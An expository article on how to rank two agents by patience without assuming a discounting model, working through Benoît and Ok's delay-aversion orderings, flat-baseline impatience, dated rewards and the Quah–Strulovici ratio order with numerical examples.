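# How to tell which of two agents is more patient without assuming a discounting model

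## Why comparing discount factors is not enough

Patience, in economics and decision theory, is an agent's readiness to give up early reward for later reward. Suppose Ann and Ben can each have 100 now or 120 in a month. Ann waits and Ben takes the 100. Ann was more patient in this choice, but ranking her as more patient in general should let us conclude that she will also wait whenever Ben would, at other amounts and dates. The ranking should also help predict who saves more or who invests in projects that pay off slowly. Economists also compare the patience of whole countries, and the same question arises for software agents trained to collect reward.

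The usual way to tell which of two agents is more patient is to compare their discount factors. An agent's discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies the value of a reward for each period of waiting, and the agent with the higher factor counts as more patient. Benoît and Ok (2007), in *Delay aversion*, gave three reasons against this method. They also remarked that economists had hardly asked how to compare attitudes to delay, apart from a little-known 1992 note by Horowitz.

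### Streams, utilities and discount functions

A reward stream lists how much an agent receives in each period. For example, (50, 0, 70) means 50 now, nothing in the next period and 70 in the one after. A dated reward is a stream with a single reward, such as 120 at delay 1. The baseline stream is what the agent will receive whatever it chooses. If a worker earns 2,000 a month and can choose a bonus of 100 now or 120 next month, the choice is between the streams (2100, 2000, ...) and (2000, 2120, ...).

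A utility function turns the amount received in a period into its value to the agent. If utility is linear, 200 is worth twice as much as 100. Curvature is the function's bend away from a straight line. For example, if utility is the square root of the amount, 100 has value 10 and 400 has value 20, so doubling the value takes four times the reward.

A discount function gives the weight of a reward at each delay, starting from 1 for an immediate reward. Three shapes recur in the literature, and the numbers below are one example of each.

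| Delay in periods | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, factor 0.9 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.349 |
| Hyperbolic, 1/(1 + 0.25t) | 1 | 0.800 | 0.667 | 0.286 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, 0.7 × 0.95^t for every delay above 0 | 1 | 0.665 | 0.632 | 0.419 |

In *Decreasing Impatience*, Chambers, Echenique and Miller (2021) measure impatience at each step by dividing each weight by the one before it. An agent with linear utility will wait one more period for a reward exactly when the earlier amount divided by the later amount is below this ratio. The ratio is 0.9 at every step for the exponential agent and climbs from 0.8 towards 1 for the hyperbolic agent. For the quasi-hyperbolic agent, it rises from 0.665 to 0.95 after the first step and stays there, because this agent applies the same extra penalty to all delayed rewards.

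Preferences are separable if a sum over periods can represent them, where each term is a time weight multiplied by the utility of that period's reward. For example, an agent with square-root utility and a discount factor of 0.9 values the stream (100, 0, 100) at 10 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 18.1. Separability is a substantial assumption because it implies that the trade-off between two periods does not depend on what happens in a third. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) point out that a separable agent's choice between Italian and Thai food tonight cannot depend on having eaten Italian last night. They see no compelling reason to believe that preferences are separable. Neither did Paul Samuelson, who introduced the exponential model in 1937 and called its central assumption "completely arbitrary".

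A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on the agent's situation or history, such as "wait one period if the later reward is at least 12 per cent larger". A partial order is a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked, and those pairs are called incomparable. Suppose one discount function ranks above another only if its weight is at least as high at every delay up to 10. The exponential function in the table then ranks above the hyperbolic one. It is incomparable with the quasi-hyperbolic one, because it has the higher weight at delay 1 but the lower weight at delay 10.

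### An agent may have no discount factor

Benoît and Ok first object that a comparison of attitudes to delay should not depend on one particular way of representing preferences. Someone who rejects the exponential model should still be able to say that one agent is more patient than another.

The exponential agent from the table is more willing to wait than the quasi-hyperbolic agent in some choices and less willing in others. Both have linear utility. Choosing between 100 now and 120 next period, the exponential agent waits, since 0.9 × 120 = 108, and the quasi-hyperbolic agent takes the 100, since 0.665 × 120 = 79.8. Choosing between 100 at delay 1 and 108 at delay 2, the exponential agent prefers the earlier reward (90 against 87.5) and the quasi-hyperbolic agent prefers the later one (66.5 against 68.2). The quasi-hyperbolic agent therefore has no single discount factor to compare with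 the exponential agent's 0.9.

People's answers in experiments also imply several discount rates, any of which could serve as "the" rate. Frederick and colleagues report a study in which Richard Thaler asked how much money, paid later, would be as good as $15 now. The median answers were $20 for a delay of one month, $50 for a year and $100 for ten years, which work out at annual discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 per cent. Choices over sequences add a further problem, because people who discount single rewards often prefer sequences that improve. In a study by Loewenstein and Sicherman, most subjects preferred a rising wage to a flat or falling one in an otherwise identical job. An exponential model with ordinary curved utility could fit that choice only with a discount factor above 1.

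A reader who is content with the exponential model may shrug at all this. The other two objections arise inside that model.

### Over dated rewards the factor is arbitrary

Some agents only choose between dated rewards, as in Benoît and Ok's example of bargaining that ends in a one-time payment to each side. Suppose such an agent ranks an amount x at delay t by the formula 0.9^t · x. Raising this formula to the power 6.58 gives 0.5^t · x^6.58, because 6.58 (ln 0.5 / ln 0.9) is the power that turns 0.9 into 0.5. Raising positive numbers to a positive power preserves their order, so the two formulas rank all dated rewards alike.

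Under both formulas, the agent prefers 120 next period to 100 now. The first gives 0.9 × 120 = 108 for the later reward, against 100 for the earlier one. The second, in units that make 100 now worth 1, gives 0.5 × 1.2^6.58, or about 1.66, for the later reward. Under both, the agent is indifferent between 100 now and 111.1 next period. The formulas describe the same agent, even though the discount factor is 0.9 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

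Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein proved the general result in 1982, and Manzini and Mariotti (2007), in *Choice Over Time*, set out its conditions:

- The agent can rank all dated rewards consistently.
- It prefers more to less at any given date.
- It prefers any positive reward sooner rather than later.
- Its preferences have no jumps.
- They are stationary, meaning that moving both rewards by the same delay never changes the choice between them.

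Under these conditions, for any discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, there is a utility function that reproduces every choice the agent makes.

The lecture slides *Intertemporal preferences* contain a short proof that any discount factor d between 0 and 1 can fit the same choices. For the agent above, 100 next period is as good as 90 now, 90 next period is as good as 81 now, and so on. We give the amount 100 a utility of 1, 90 a utility of d, and 81 a utility of d². Between 90 and 100, utility can follow any continuous rising curve that joins the two values. We multiply that curve by d to fill in the utilities between 81 and 90, and repeat for smaller amounts. Stationarity guarantees that the finished function agrees with the agent's choices at every delay. With d = 0.9, the utility function can be a straight line. With d = 0.5, it has to be much steeper, which exactly cancels the heavier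 discounting.

The discount factor isn't even necessary. Manzini and Mariotti point out that, for positive rewards, subtracting the delay from a suitable utility works just as well. Here the formula is 9.49 · ln x − t, in which each period of waiting lowers the value by one unit.

Comparing discount factors can therefore rank two agents in the wrong order. An agent who ranks dated rewards by 0.5^t · x^10 will give up 100 now for anything above 107.2 next period, while an agent who ranks them by 0.9^t · x requires more than 111.1. The first agent is more willing to wait, even though its discount factor is much lower.

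Manzini and Mariotti note that one would need some outside method of fixing the utility function to read the discount factor as a measure of impatience. Choices between gambles are the obvious method, and correcting for utility in this way can change the factor a lot. Suppose somebody is indifferent between 100 now and 121 in a year. The yearly factor is 100/121, or 0.83, if utility is linear, but 10/11, or 0.91, if it is a square root. In *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences*, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008) measured attitudes to risk and to delay in an experiment with Danish adults. Most subjects were averse to risk, and once the estimates allowed for this, discount rates were significantly lower than in earlier studies.

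The method requires assuming that the same utility function applies to both gambles and delays. It also makes the judgment of an agent's patience depend on the agent's attitude to risk, even when every reward is certain.

### Curvature changes who takes the reward early

This freedom disappears once agents choose among whole streams. Raising utilities to a power no longer preserves the agent's ranking, because a power of a sum is not the sum of the powers. An exponential agent's choices over streams fix the discount factor exactly and the utility function up to its scale and zero point. Benoît and Ok's third objection is that comparing discount factors is still misleading.

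Two agents each have 100 units to divide between this period and the next. The first has linear utility and a discount factor of 0.95. Each unit it moves to the next period loses 5% of its value, so it takes all 100 now. The second has square-root utility and a discount factor of 0.6. It chooses the amount c for this period that maximizes √c + 0.6 · √(100 − c), which happens when one more unit would add the same value in either period. The later amount must then be 0.6² = 0.36 times the earlier one, so this agent takes 73.5 now and leaves 26.5 for later, even though its discount factor is lower. This split has a total value of 11.66, compared with 10 for taking everything now.

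An observer would call the first agent more impatient, despite its much higher discount factor. Frederick and colleagues describe how diminishing marginal utility leads an agent to spread consumption over time, while a preference for the present leads it to concentrate consumption now. The discount factor measures only the preference for the present.

Which agent is more willing to wait depends on the baseline stream. If neither has any other income in either period, the linear agent gives up 100 now for anything above 105.3 next period, while the square-root agent requires more than 277.8. A ranking that must hold for every baseline therefore leaves the two agents incomparable.

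Benoît and Ok call one agent more delay averse than another if, whenever the other prefers the earlier of two gains, this one does too, for every baseline stream. They prove that among exponential agents, the more delay averse one can never have the higher discount factor. So if two such agents have different factors, the one with the higher factor can't be more delay averse, but as the example shows, the one with the lower factor may not be either.

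If two agents have the same utility function, the one with the lower discount factor is less patient. Economists have mostly relied on this case. Studies that compare the impatience of social classes, for example, often have to assume that everybody values money alike. Benoît and Ok accept this practice for working out what happens when the discount factor in a single model changes, but they find it hard to defend for real comparisons. If the question is whether one country is richer because its citizens are more patient, the countries' preferences may clearly differ in other ways, and it is arbitrary to assume that they differ only in the discount factor.

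Even when two agents share a utility function, comparing their discount factors may not settle which is more patient, because patience can be defined in another way. *Comparative Patience* (Whitmeyer, 2024) compares agents by how much of a stream's value they lose when rewards are delayed. Suppose two agents with linear utility, one with a discount factor of 0.6 and the other with 0.2, both expect 10 now and 1 next period. If the 1 is delayed by another period, the first agent loses 2.3 per cent of the stream's value and the second loses only 1.6 per cent, because the second already gave future rewards little weight. On this definition, neither agent is more patient. Over an infinite horizon, the definition cannot rank any two exponential discounters with different factors, a result Whitmeyer calls troubling. The definition also depends partly on the model, because it compares the sizes of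 utility losses, which choices do not reveal directly.

### What a ranking has to do instead

Benoît and Ok took their standard from the theory of risk, where economists had solved the corresponding problem by the end of the 1960s. One agent is more risk averse than another if, whenever the other prefers a sure sum to a gamble, the first does too. This definition refers only to choices, not utility functions, so it applies to agents of any kind. If the agents maximise expected utility, we can rank them by comparing the curvature of their utility functions at each level of wealth, as measured by the Arrow-Pratt coefficient. The ranking then helps predict behaviour, such as demand for insurance or the spread of investments in a portfolio.

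An ordering of agents by patience should meet the same three requirements. Its definition should refer only to what the agents choose, so that it applies to an exponential agent, a hyperbolic one, or one whose preferences are not separable. In special models it should reduce to an easy test, because nobody can check every pair of rewards against every baseline stream. Finally, it should imply something about what the agents go on to do, such as which of two countries builds up more capital. Discount factors are easy to compare, which partly explains their popularity, but they fail the first requirement, and they don't reliably predict what the agents go on to do unless the agents share a utility function. An ordering that does better will usually be partial, because for some pairs, such as the linear and square-root agents, which one is more patient changes from one choice to the next. Giving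 each agent a single number would hide this.

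## Three orderings defined by choices alone

If neither agent has any other income, the square-root agent with a discount factor of 0.6 demands a much larger later reward to wait than the linear agent with a factor of 0.95. If both have plenty now and nothing next period, the square-root agent is the one that waits. Benoît and Ok therefore define three orderings that use the same kind of choice and differ only in the baselines of other income they cover. "More delay averse" covers every baseline, "more impatient" covers baselines that are equal in every period, and "more delay averse on dated rewards" covers only a baseline of zero.

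A zero baseline is flat, and flat baselines are a subset of all baselines. So an agent that is more delay averse than another is also more impatient, and a more impatient agent is also more delay averse on dated rewards. Neither converse holds, as examples below show.

### Every baseline: more delay averse

Let U(x) be a number that says how highly Ann ranks the stream x, and V(x) the same for Ben. These numbers need not be discounted sums. Benoît and Ok assume only that more reward in any period is better and that a small change in a stream never makes its rank jump. Write ω for the baseline and "ω + a at s" for the baseline with an amount a added in period s. Ben is more delay averse than Ann if, for every baseline ω, all periods s and t with s earlier than t, and all amounts a and b,

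U(ω + a at s) ≥ U(ω + b at t) implies V(ω + a at s) ≥ V(ω + b at t),

and the same implication holds with > in place of ≥.

Whenever Ann prefers the earlier gain, Ben must also prefer it in her position. Suppose both earn 2,000 a month and win a prize they can take as 100 in March or 120 in April. If Ann takes the 100, Ben must take it too, but if she waits, he may do either. The same must hold for every other prize, and when both expect to be out of work in March or in April.

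The matching condition for payments is that whenever Ann would rather pay b later than pay a earlier, so would Ben. It adds nothing new if the comparison covers every baseline, because a choice between payments is also a choice between gains on a lower baseline. If Ann has 2,000 a month and must pay either 100 in March or 120 in April, she chooses between the streams (1900, 2000) and (2000, 1880). She would face the same two streams if her baseline were (1900, 1880) and she could gain either 100 in March or 120 in April.

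### From two dates to whole plans

Few real decisions affect only two dates. Horowitz (1992), in *Comparative impatience*, proposed an ordering that covers exchanges across more than two dates, and Benoît and Ok restate it for separate periods. A stream y single-crosses a stream x from above if y is at least as high as x up to some date and no higher from then on. For example, (120, 90, 90) single-crosses (100, 100, 100) from above. In Horowitz's ordering, Ben is more averse to delay than Ann if, for every pair of streams that cross in this way, he prefers the front-loaded stream whenever she does.

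Benoît and Ok's Theorem 1 shows that this test, though it looks far more demanding, gives the same ordering as the test with one gain at each of two dates. One direction is immediate, because adding a gain at an early date instead of a late one produces streams that cross once. For the other direction, they break a long exchange into swaps between two dates.

Here is how that works if Ann has linear utility and a discount factor of 0.9. She values (120, 90, 90) at 273.9 and (100, 100, 100) at 271, so she prefers the front-loaded stream. An extra 9 now would exactly make up for losing 10 next period, and an extra 8.1 now would make up for losing 10 in the period after. She is therefore indifferent between all three of these streams:

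(100, 100, 100), (109, 90, 100), (117.1, 90, 90)

Each step along the row replaces a later amount with an earlier one. Ann is willing to make each swap, so Ben is too if he is more delay averse. He then likes (117.1, 90, 90) at least as much as the flat stream, and he likes (120, 90, 90) even more because the first amount is 2.9 larger.

The general proof needs continuity to guarantee that an exactly compensating amount exists. As the early gain grows from too little to too much, it must pass a point where Ann is indifferent. Monotonicity, the assumption that more is better, ensures that the compensations never total more than the early gain on offer. If the losses never end, there are infinitely many swaps, and continuity ensures that Ben's preference also holds in the limit.

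When the front-loaded stream is higher in several early periods, we use induction on the number of those periods. We pair one early gain with just enough of the later losses to leave Ann indifferent. The argument above shows that Ben accepts this partial exchange. The remaining exchange has one fewer early gain, so the induction hypothesis applies. The proof doesn't require a discount function or separable preferences.

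We can also use Theorem 1 to define the ordering by investments. An investment costs something in one period and pays returns in later ones, so the stream without it single-crosses the stream with it from above. If Ann turns down an investment, a more delay averse Ben does too. For instance, with linear utility and a discount factor of 0.9, Ann turns down a project that costs 100 now and returns 40 in each of the next three periods, because she values the returns at 97.6. Conversely, if Ben turns down every investment that Ann would turn down, whatever their shared baseline, he is more delay averse than she is, because passing up 100 now to get 120 next period is itself an investment.

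The prediction does not extend to projects with costs at the end. Suppose a mine costs 100 to open, brings in 230 the next period and costs 132 to clean up the period after that. A linear agent with a factor of 0.95 turns it down, since its total value is −0.6. A linear agent with a factor of 0.87 accepts it, at a value of about 0.2, even though this agent is more delay averse. The streams with and without the mine cross twice, so Theorem 1 doesn't apply.

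### Comparing marginal rates of substitution

Checking every baseline is impossible in practice, but separable preferences allow a shortcut. The marginal rate of substitution is how much extra reward in a later period t an agent needs for each small unit that it gives up in an earlier period s. Let Ann have the utility function u and the discount function α, and Ben v and β. A dash marks the slope of a utility function, which is the value of one more small unit. By Theorem 2(d), if the utility functions are smooth, Ben is more delay averse than Ann exactly when

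β(s)v′(x) / β(t)v′(y) ≥ α(s)u′(x) / α(t)u′(y)

for all s earlier than t and all positive x and y, where x is the total amount received in period s and y the total in period t. The left side is Ben's marginal rate of substitution and the right side is Ann's. It is enough to check neighbouring periods. Mutlu (2013), in *Delay Aversion Under a General Class of Preferences*, carries the same test over to differentiable preferences that are not separable.

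If an agent wants to smooth consumption, its rate depends on x and y. For an agent with square-root utility and a discount factor of 0.6, the rate between this period and the next is √(y/x)/0.6. This is 3.33 if the agent has 100 now and 400 next period, and 0.83 if the amounts are reversed. The agent with linear utility and a discount factor of 0.95 has a rate of 1.05 in both cases, so neither agent always has the higher rate.

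Three corollaries follow from the formula. If x and y are equal, the slopes cancel on each side, leaving β(s)/β(t) ≥ α(s)/α(t). Ben can therefore be more delay averse than Ann only if his discount function falls at least as fast as hers between every pair of dates. For exponential agents, a lower discount factor is necessary but not sufficient (Corollary 1).

If Ann and Ben have the same utility function, the slopes cancel for all x and y, and the condition on the discount functions is sufficient as well as necessary (Corollary 2). An exponential agent with a lower discount factor is then less patient. With other discount functions, an agent can have a lower weight at every delay without being less patient. For example, weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.58 at delays 0, 1 and 2 are never above weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.8, but they fall by only 3 per cent between delays 1 and 2, while the higher weights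 fall by 11 per cent.

By the second half of Corollary 2, two agents with the same discount function are comparable only if their utility functions are the same up to scale. To see why, suppose v′(x)/v′(y) ≥ u′(x)/u′(y) for all x and y. Exchanging x and y reverses the inequality, so the two sides must be equal. If we hold an agent's discount factor fixed and change its utility function other than by rescaling it, the new agent and the original can't be ranked by delay aversion.

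Agents with different utility functions may still be comparable if their discount factors are far enough apart. Let h be the function that turns Ann's utility into Ben's, so that v(x) = h(u(x)), and let α and β now stand for Ann's and Ben's discount factors. If both are exponential agents, then by Corollary 3 Ben is more delay averse exactly when the smallest slope of h is at least β/α times the largest. Suppose Ann has linear utility and a factor of 0.9, and Ben has a factor of 0.6 and a utility function whose slope falls gradually from 1 towards 0.7 as the amount grows. Ben is more delay averse because 0.6/0.9 is about 0.67, which is below 0.7. Even when he is rich now and poor next period, he needs at least 1.17 later for each small unit given up now, while Ann needs 1.11.

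### Power utilities and bounded ranges

Many economic models use a power utility function, u(x) = x^(1−σ)/(1−σ), with 0 ≤ σ < 1. It is linear when σ = 0 and proportional to √x when σ = 0.5. Benoît and Ok show that two exponential discounters with these utility functions can never be ranked by delay aversion if their values of σ differ, whatever their discount factors.

The trouble comes from amounts near zero, where the slope of the square root grows without limit. A square-root agent with a factor of 0.1 discounts very heavily. Yet if it has 10,000 now and nothing next period, it will give up 1 now for anything above 0.0025 next period. If it has 1 now and 10,000 next period, it requires about 2,100. A linear agent with a factor of 0.95 requires about 1.05 in either case. Lowering the square-root agent's factor further would only move the point at which the order flips.

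The ordering fails for one of the most common families of utility functions, but hardly anyone's income swings between 10,000 and nothing. Benoît and Ok suggest in a footnote that if there is reason to believe consumption always lies within certain bounds, we can test only streams that stay within them.

Under this restricted definition, some agents with different utilities can be compared. The square-root agent's rate of substitution is lowest when it has the highest possible amount now and the lowest possible amount next period. With a factor of 0.6, this rate is √(lowest/highest)/0.6, which is at least the linear agent's 1/0.95 if the highest amount is at most 2.5 times the lowest. So if both agents always have between 1,000 and 2,500 per period, including the reward under test, the square-root agent is more delay averse.

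The permitted range depends on how long a period is. Suppose 0.95 and 0.6 are yearly factors, but the agents can also choose between rewards a month apart. The ratio of their monthly factors is about 0.96, so by the same calculation the highest amount can be only 8 per cent above the lowest. As periods get shorter, the utility functions have less room to differ. In Horowitz's note time is continuous, and his ordering can compare exponential agents only if their utility functions are the same apart from scale and zero point. Benoît and Ok get more comparisons because they work with separate periods. A report that one agent is more delay averse than another should therefore state the shortest delay used in the comparison.

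### Flat baselines: more impatient

An agent may take a reward early because it is short of income now, or because it prefers early rewards as such. Benoît and Ok find both motives in Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk and Irving Fisher, two earlier economists who wrote on time preference. Benoît and Ok give the example of someone with a baseline of (0, 10, 10, ...) who can add 10 in any one period and chooses to add it now. This choice is weak evidence of a taste for early reward, because the same person might add the 10 to the next period if the baseline were (10, 0, 10, ...).

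The baseline can change which of two agents looks more patient. Take the linear agent with a factor of 0.95 and the square-root agent with a factor of 0.6. On the baseline (10, 0), offered 10 now or 10 next period, the linear agent takes the 10 now and the square-root agent waits. On the baseline (10, 10), offered 10 now or 12 next period, the linear agent waits and the square-root agent takes the 10 now.

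The ordering "more delay averse" is meant to combine the two motives. To isolate the pure preference for early reward, Benoît and Ok call Ben more impatient than Ann if the conditions for gains and for payments both hold on every constant baseline (ω₀ = ω₁ = ω₂ = …), where no period has less than another before the choice.

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, use a choice of this kind, in which an agent who receives $15,000 every year can have a bonus of $5,000 in year 5 or $6,000 in year 10. With linear utility and exponential discounting, the agent prefers the later bonus if its yearly discount rate is below about 4 per cent. The paper also shows that if a random error enters the value of each payment stream, the chance of choosing the later bonus falls until the discount rate reaches about 19 per cent and then rises. At very high rates both bonuses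 are worth almost nothing to the agent, so the chance of choosing either one approaches one half. All three orderings compare preferences, and the frequencies of noisy choices can rank two agents wrongly.

On flat baselines, the condition for payments is no longer redundant. For example, suppose a linear agent with a discount factor of 0.95 and a square-root agent with a factor of 0.9 each have a baseline of 100 in every period and must choose between paying 96 now and paying 100 next period. The linear agent pays later, since 0.95 × 100 is less than 96. The square-root agent would lose 0.9 × 10 = 9 units of utility by paying later but only 10 − √4 = 8 by paying now, so it pays now. It would pass every test of greater impatience that uses gains, because it has the lower factor and its utility is concave (each extra unit adds less than the one before). But it does not count as more impatient,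 because its reluctance to be left with nothing next period leads it to pay now when the linear agent pays later.

With a factor of 0.6, the square-root agent would pay later and is more impatient than the linear agent. For separable preferences, Theorem 3 shows that one agent is more impatient than another exactly when the function that turns one agent's utility into the other's is neither too concave nor too convex, with limits set by the discount functions. Against a linear agent with a factor of 0.95, a square-root agent is more impatient if its factor is at most 0.776 and less impatient if its factor is at least 0.975. Between those values, the two are incomparable. As with delay aversion, a more impatient agent can't have the higher discount factor, and two agents with the same discount function but genuinely different utility functions are incomparable.

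A flat baseline removes the effect of curvature only for very small rewards, because the slopes then cancel and leave just the discount function. Milton Friedman and George Stigler, among others, therefore measured pure time preference by the marginal rate of substitution on constant streams. A large reward lifts one period well above the rest, so curvature still affects the choice.

*Random Discounted Expected Utility* (Apesteguia, Ballester and Gutiérrez-Daza, 2023) gives an example in which two agents each have 100 in every period and can add either 71.5 now or 80 next period. One agent has a discount factor of 0.91 and strongly curved, nearly logarithmic utility. The other has a discount factor of 0.9 and linear utility. Only the agent with the higher discount factor takes the earlier amount. If the rewards are 7.15 and 8 instead, both agents wait.

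Apesteguia and colleagues prove that if a population's utility functions become more curved, its choices between single dated rewards shift towards the earlier one, but it divides a budget more evenly between two dates. Someone who saw only the choices between single rewards might conclude that the population had become less patient, when it had developed a stronger preference for spreading rewards evenly over time.

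### A zero baseline: dated rewards

Ben is more delay averse than Ann on dated rewards if, for all s earlier than t and all amounts a and b,

U(a at s) ≥ U(b at t) implies V(a at s) ≥ V(b at t),

and again with > in place of ≥, where each stream contains nothing else. There is no condition for payments, since an agent with nothing cannot pay. Benoît and Ok call this ordering "cryonic" because the agents choose as if they were frozen in all the other periods. It fits the many experiments in which people compare two sums at two dates and the researchers assume that they ignore everything in between.

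Here the agent has the same resources at both dates, apart from the reward, and can't spread the reward over time. The choice depends only on how much larger a reward must be to make up for its delay. That increase depends on both discounting and the curvature of utility, so this ordering does not isolate a pure preference for early reward.

Discount factors can give the wrong order for dated rewards even with ordinary utility functions. Suppose an agent with linear utility and a discount factor of 0.4, and an agent with square-root utility and a factor of 0.5, each choose between 100 now and a larger amount next period. The linear agent needs 250 to wait, because 0.4 × 250 = 100. The square-root agent needs 400, because 0.5 × √400 = 10 = √100. Over two periods, the amounts rise to 625 and 1,600. The square-root agent demands more for waiting at every size of reward, and the gap widens with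 delay, so it is more delay averse on dated rewards despite its higher discount factor.

Any two exponential agents with power utility can be compared in this setting. An agent with factor d and curvature σ ranks dated rewards exactly as a linear agent with factor d^(1/(1−σ)) would. For the square-root agent, that factor is 0.5² = 0.25, which we can compare with 0.4.

Theorem 4 gives the test for all exponential agents. If Ann and Ben have discount factors α and β, and h converts Ann's utility into Ben's, then Ben is more delay averse on dated rewards exactly when h(αz) ≥ βh(z) for every utility level z. In the example, h is the square root, α is 0.4 and β is 0.5. Ben is more delay averse because √(0.4z) is about 0.63√z, which is at least 0.5√z.

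Delay aversion can also rank two agents with the same discount function. With a discount factor of 0.9, a linear agent gives up 100 now for anything above 111.1 next period, while a square-root agent requires more than 123.5. Benoît and Ok prove that making an agent's utility function more concave, with the discount factor unchanged, makes the agent more delay averse on dated rewards. When utility grows slowly in proportion to its current level, the later reward has to be much larger to outweigh the discount.

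These verdicts may change if the agents have even a modest baseline income. Suppose the linear agent with a factor of 0.4 and the square-root agent with a factor of 0.5 each have an income of 1,000 in every period. To pass up a reward of 100 now, the linear agent needs 250 next period, but the square-root agent needs only about 205. Both rewards are small relative to an income of 1,000, so the square-root curve is nearly straight over that range, and the agent with the higher discount factor needs the smaller reward.

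The table shows which agent of each pair is the less patient one under each ordering.

| Pair of agents | Dated rewards | Flat baselines | Every baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear 0.9 and linear 0.8 | Linear 0.8 | Linear 0.8 | Linear 0.8 |
| Linear 0.95 and square-root 0.6 | Square-root 0.6 | Square-root 0.6 | Incomparable |
| Linear 0.4 and square-root 0.5 | Square-root 0.5 | Incomparable | Incomparable |

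### Which ordering to use

To predict how agents will save or invest when their other income may change, we need the "more delay averse" ordering. Benoît and Ok show that a more delay averse country never builds up more capital, but a country that is merely more impatient can. If we know the range within which incomes move, we should restrict the test to that range. This makes more agents comparable without weakening predictions about that range.

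The "more impatient" ordering suits questions about why agents differ. If one household borrows and another saves, the first may have a stronger taste for early reward, or it may expect its income to rise. Testing both on flat baselines removes the difference in expected income. The test should include payments as well as gains, and rewards of several sizes, because choices between small rewards mostly reflect discounting, while the curvature of utility also affects choices between large ones.

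The ordering on dated rewards is the right one for one-off payments to agents with nothing else at stake, as in some models of bargaining. It leaves the fewest pairs of agents incomparable and is the easiest to test. It is harder to justify in experiments, because most participants have other income and the researcher seldom knows how much of it they take into account when they choose.

Because the orderings are nested, a test using only dated rewards can rule out all three. If Ben strictly prefers to wait for a dated reward when Ann would take the earlier one, he is not more delay averse than she is on dated rewards, so he can't be more impatient or more delay averse either. If he takes the earlier reward every time she does, all three orderings remain possible, and only choices on other baselines can distinguish them.

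## Comparing two discount functions of any shape

The baseline matters in the three orderings only because it can change how much an extra unit of reward is worth. If both agents value reward linearly, an extra 100 in a given period adds the same value whatever else arrives. All three orderings then rank the agents the same way, based only on their discount functions. Chambers and colleagues mention that experimenters can create such rewards by paying in lottery tickets for a fixed prize. To an agent that maximises expected utility, 20 tickets are worth exactly twice as much as 10. With such rewards, we can compare discount functions without assuming that they are exponential, hyperbolic or any other shape.

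### The ratio order

Let α be Ann's discount function and β Ben's. Quah and Strulovici (2013), in *Discounting, Values, and Decisions*, count Ann as more patient if the ratio α(t)/β(t) never falls as the delay t grows. If both discount exponentially, Ann with a factor of 0.9 and Ben with 0.8, the ratio is 1, 1.125, 1.266 and so on, so Ann is more patient. In discrete time, it is enough to check that α(t+1)/α(t) is at least β(t+1)/β(t) for every t. In continuous time, Ann's discount rate, which is the proportional rate at which her discount function falls, must never exceed Ben's. Benoît and Ok reach the same condition as a corollary for agents who share a utility function, while Quah and Strulovici use it to predict which agent abandons a project first.

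The ratio order holds exactly when, in any choice between two dated rewards, Ann waits whenever Ben does (their Proposition 1).

Suppose first that the ratio α/β never falls as the delay grows, and that Ben prefers b at a later delay t to a at an earlier delay s. Then β(t)b > β(s)a, so β(t)/β(s) > a/b. Because the ratio never falls, α(t)/α(s) ≥ β(t)/β(s), and therefore α(t)/α(s) > a/b. This gives α(t)b > α(s)a, so Ann also prefers to wait for b.

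Now suppose that the ratio falls somewhere, so that α(t)/α(s) < β(t)/β(s) for some s earlier than t. If both agents choose between 1 at delay t and an amount a at delay s, with a strictly between those two fractions, Ben waits because β(t) > β(s)a, and Ann takes the earlier reward because α(t) < α(s)a. Neither half of the proof requires the weights to fall with delay, so the result also covers an agent that prefers later rewards.

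### A hyperbolic agent and an exponential agent

The order leaves many pairs unranked. One such pair is a hyperbolic agent with the discount function 1/(1+t) and an exponential agent with 0.7^t. The table gives each agent's step ratio and required premium, which is how much larger the later reward must be for the agent to be indifferent.

| Waiting from one delay to the next | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 |
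|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step ratio, 1/(1+t) | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| Required premium, 1/(1+t) | 100% | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| Step ratio, 0.7^t | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Required premium, 0.7^t | 43% | 43% | 43% | 43% |

Offered 100 now or 160 next period, the exponential agent waits and the hyperbolic agent takes the 100. Offered 100 at delay 3 or 130 at delay 4, the hyperbolic agent waits and the exponential agent takes the 100. The ratio of the hyperbolic discount function to the exponential one falls from 1 to 0.714 and 0.680 over the first two periods, then rises to 0.729 and 0.833 over the next two, so neither agent is more patient.

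An experimenter could easily miss this, because the exponential function has the higher weight at every delay from 1 to 5. If the smaller reward is always immediate and the larger one never comes later than delay 5, the exponential agent waits whenever the hyperbolic agent does. The disagreement appears only when both rewards are in the future or the delay is longer than 5. At delay 6, for example, the hyperbolic agent needs 700 to give up 100 now, and the exponential agent needs 850.

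A hyperbolic agent's step ratios climb towards 1, so they eventually pass any constant factor below 1. Over an unlimited horizon, an exponential agent can therefore never rank above a hyperbolic one. The hyperbolic agent ranks above the exponential one if its first step ratio exceeds the exponential agent's constant factor. For example, the first ratio of 1/(1+0.25t) is 0.8, so an agent with this discount function is more patient at every step than one with 0.7^t. If only some delays matter, we can restrict the comparison to those. An agent with 0.7^t is more patient than one with 1/(1+t) up to delay 2, and less patient from then on.

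### Ranking agents by what a delay costs them

Economists who study repeated games often call players patient when their discount factor is close to 1, which makes the discounted value of a stream high. Whitmeyer, who compares agents by what they lose from a delay, objects that Alice may value a stream more highly than Bob does, both before and after a delay, even when the delay makes only Alice worse off. Bob then seems more patient.

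The comparison needs a definition of "later" for whole streams. A stream x dominates a stream y if, at every date, the total received so far under x is at least the total received so far under y. For example, (3, 0, 1) dominates (1, 2, 1), because their running totals are 3, 3, 4 and 1, 3, 4. Neither (2, 0, 3) nor (1, 3, 1) dominates the other, because the first has the larger total after one period but the smaller total after two.

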